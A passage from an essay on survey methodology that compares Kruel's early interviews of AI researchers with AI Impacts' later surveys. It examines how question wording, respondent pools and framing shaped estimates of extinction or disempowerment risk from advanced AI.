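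The same comparison is relevant to an old suspicion that Kruel's respondents were calm because the danger was new to them. In 2023, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9%. That could mean thinking about AI risk makes people more worried, or that worried people think about it more.

In 2023, 95% of people who started the survey finished it, compared with 73% in 2022. If those who dropped out were less worried than the rest, that would help explain why the mean probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023.

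AI Impacts also avoided the phrase "badly done AI" and its misleading definition. Its direct question assumes nothing about how the AI is built, or even that anyone builds it. That makes the question easy to understand, but the answer combines the chance that advanced AI arrives with the chance that it is disastrous, two probabilities that one of Kruel's readers had wanted to separate.

### How far wording moves the answer

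AI Impacts gave different versions of the direct question to randomly chosen groups. On average such groups hold the same opinions, so any difference too large to be chance must come from the wording. Kruel's five wordings went to different people at different times, which makes that kind of comparison impossible. The 2023 results were:

| Question | People | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
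| "Extremely bad" outcome, supposing high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from "human inability to control" advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the second, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The third question should never get a higher answer than the second, because extinction caused by failing to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by advances in AI. But the third got the higher median. Chance alone would produce a four-point gap between groups of this size about one time in ten, so the difference may be a fluke. If it isn't, naming a cause made extinction seem more likely by making it easier to imagine.

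The time limit modestly lowered the share of researchers who gave a probability of 10% or more, from 47% to 41%. Most researchers in 2023 seem to have been thinking of the coming century even without the limit, unlike Donald Loveland, who had answered "Ultimately 95%".

The first two rows differ most in their means, 9% and 16.2%, and the order is surprising. Suppose that only high-level machine intelligence could cause extinction or disempowerment, and that everyone would call either of them extremely bad. Then

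P(extinction or disempowerment) = P(it is built) × P(extinction or disempowerment | it is built),

and the left side can't be larger than the last factor, which in turn can't be larger than the chance of an extremely bad outcome. Dividing the two means to find the chance that anyone builds such a machine gives 16.2 ÷ 9, or 180%.

Both assumptions could be wrong. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, AI might cause extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence. Some researchers, perhaps including Peter Gacs, may also not think that losing power to machines is extremely bad. But the question format probably matters more. Respondents who have to divide 100% among five outcomes are reminded of the four that aren't catastrophic, unlike those asked only about extinction.

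All of these questions ask directly about a terrible outcome and have respondents fill in a probability. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to that framing, and reports critics' complaint that speculation about the future distracts people from harms AI already does, such as discrimination. AI Impacts can reply that its four questions got similar medians, and that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation before any mention of extinction. That shows the result doesn't depend on small changes to the survey, but all four questions use the framing the article objects to.

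Larger changes to a question can have far larger effects. Grace and her colleagues describe an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. When the question included examples of the odds of rare events, the estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers and might be harder to sway, but there is no good reason to think that examples wouldn't affect them. A person who feels that extinction is very unlikely may write 1% or 5% in a blank box because smaller numbers don't come to mind. Kruel didn't give examples either, but he did include a mathematical formula, which may have made answers like 0.001 or 10^-20 feel more natural.

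Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about deepfakes.

The wording of a question also affects the dates people give, and Kruel's format probably made a difference. He asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents in the same way, and asked the other half how likely the milestone was by certain fixed years. In 2023 the first half put a 50% chance 17 years away, while the second half put it 34 years away. Many of the dates in Kruel's interviews might have been considerably later if he had asked about fixed years instead.

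### From "near zero" to several per cent

Ten of the 28 people Kruel interviewed on LessWrong gave a probability of human extinction, and their median was 0.1%. In AI Impacts' later surveys, the median has never been below 5%. This difference may not mean that researchers became fifty times as worried.

Most of the jump in risk estimates between Kruel's interviews and the later surveys more likely comes from the change of method than from a change in opinion. The dates of the surveys are the best evidence for this. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was already 5% in 2016, only four years after most of the interviews, and it was still 5% in 2023. Between those two surveys, ChatGPT was released and researchers brought forward their even-odds date for high-level machine intelligence from 2061 to 2047. If the numbers measured opinion alone, researchers would have changed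 their minds enormously between 2012 and 2016, when the method also changed, and then, at the median, not at all while the technology was transformed.

The median can shift even when the method hardly changes. In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues put almost the same question to authors from the same two conferences, and the median answer was 2% (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). A difference of a few points between surveys may therefore mean very little. The gap between 0.1% and 5% is proportionally much bigger and needs other explanations.

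One difference between the interviews and the later surveys is who answered. Several of Kruel's respondents were retired or near the end of their careers. The conference authors had worked in their area of AI for a median of five years, so many of those who replied in 2023 were probably not AI researchers in 2012 and had no earlier opinion to change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of people can matter. It put a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' direct question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, and the median answer before the event began was between 40% and 60%.

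The questions also covered different outcomes. Kruel asked about extinction, while AI Impacts' direct question also included permanent and severe disempowerment. Somebody who sees a 1% chance of extinction and a further 9% chance of disempowerment would tell Kruel 1% and AI Impacts 10%. Michael Dyer, who gave 100% for "loss of dominance", would have given AI Impacts a very high number. Karger and his colleagues asked only about extinction by 2100, and got a median of 3% from AI experts and 0.38% from "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. These are lower than most of AI Impacts' figures, though the groups were small and the respondents were again different people.

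The broader outcome doesn't explain the gap on its own. The median is still 0.1% after adding Dyer's 100% to the ten numbers and replacing Gacs's 1% with something high because he expected people to lose control. The missing numbers don't explain the gap either. For the median of all 28 to reach 5%, about 13 of the 18 people who gave no figure would need to have meant 5% or more, and several of them wrote "tiny", "epsilon" or "near zero". As a group, the people who answered Kruel did sound less worried than the 2016 conference authors. But they knew that their colleagues could read their answers, while the conference authors answered anonymously.

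The comparison is even odder because the questions set different conditions. Most of Kruel's respondents had to assume the AI already existed, which should have made their figures higher than those in AI Impacts' surveys. But some, such as Paul Cohen, seem to have ignored this assumption, which would have lowered their answers by an amount nobody can now work out.

Comparing AI Impacts' surveys with each other is a safer way to tell whether opinion really changed. The share of researchers who want society to give safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. The question stayed almost the same, and most of the rise came before ChatGPT's release. Researchers were more divided about the pace of AI progress in 2024. When asked what speed over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than at present and 34% chose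 slower.

A newer survey suggests that this balance has changed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A real shift would be no surprise after a year of incidents and paused training runs. But AI Impacts didn't offer "slowing or stopping" as a choice, so comparing the two percentages can't show the size of any shift.
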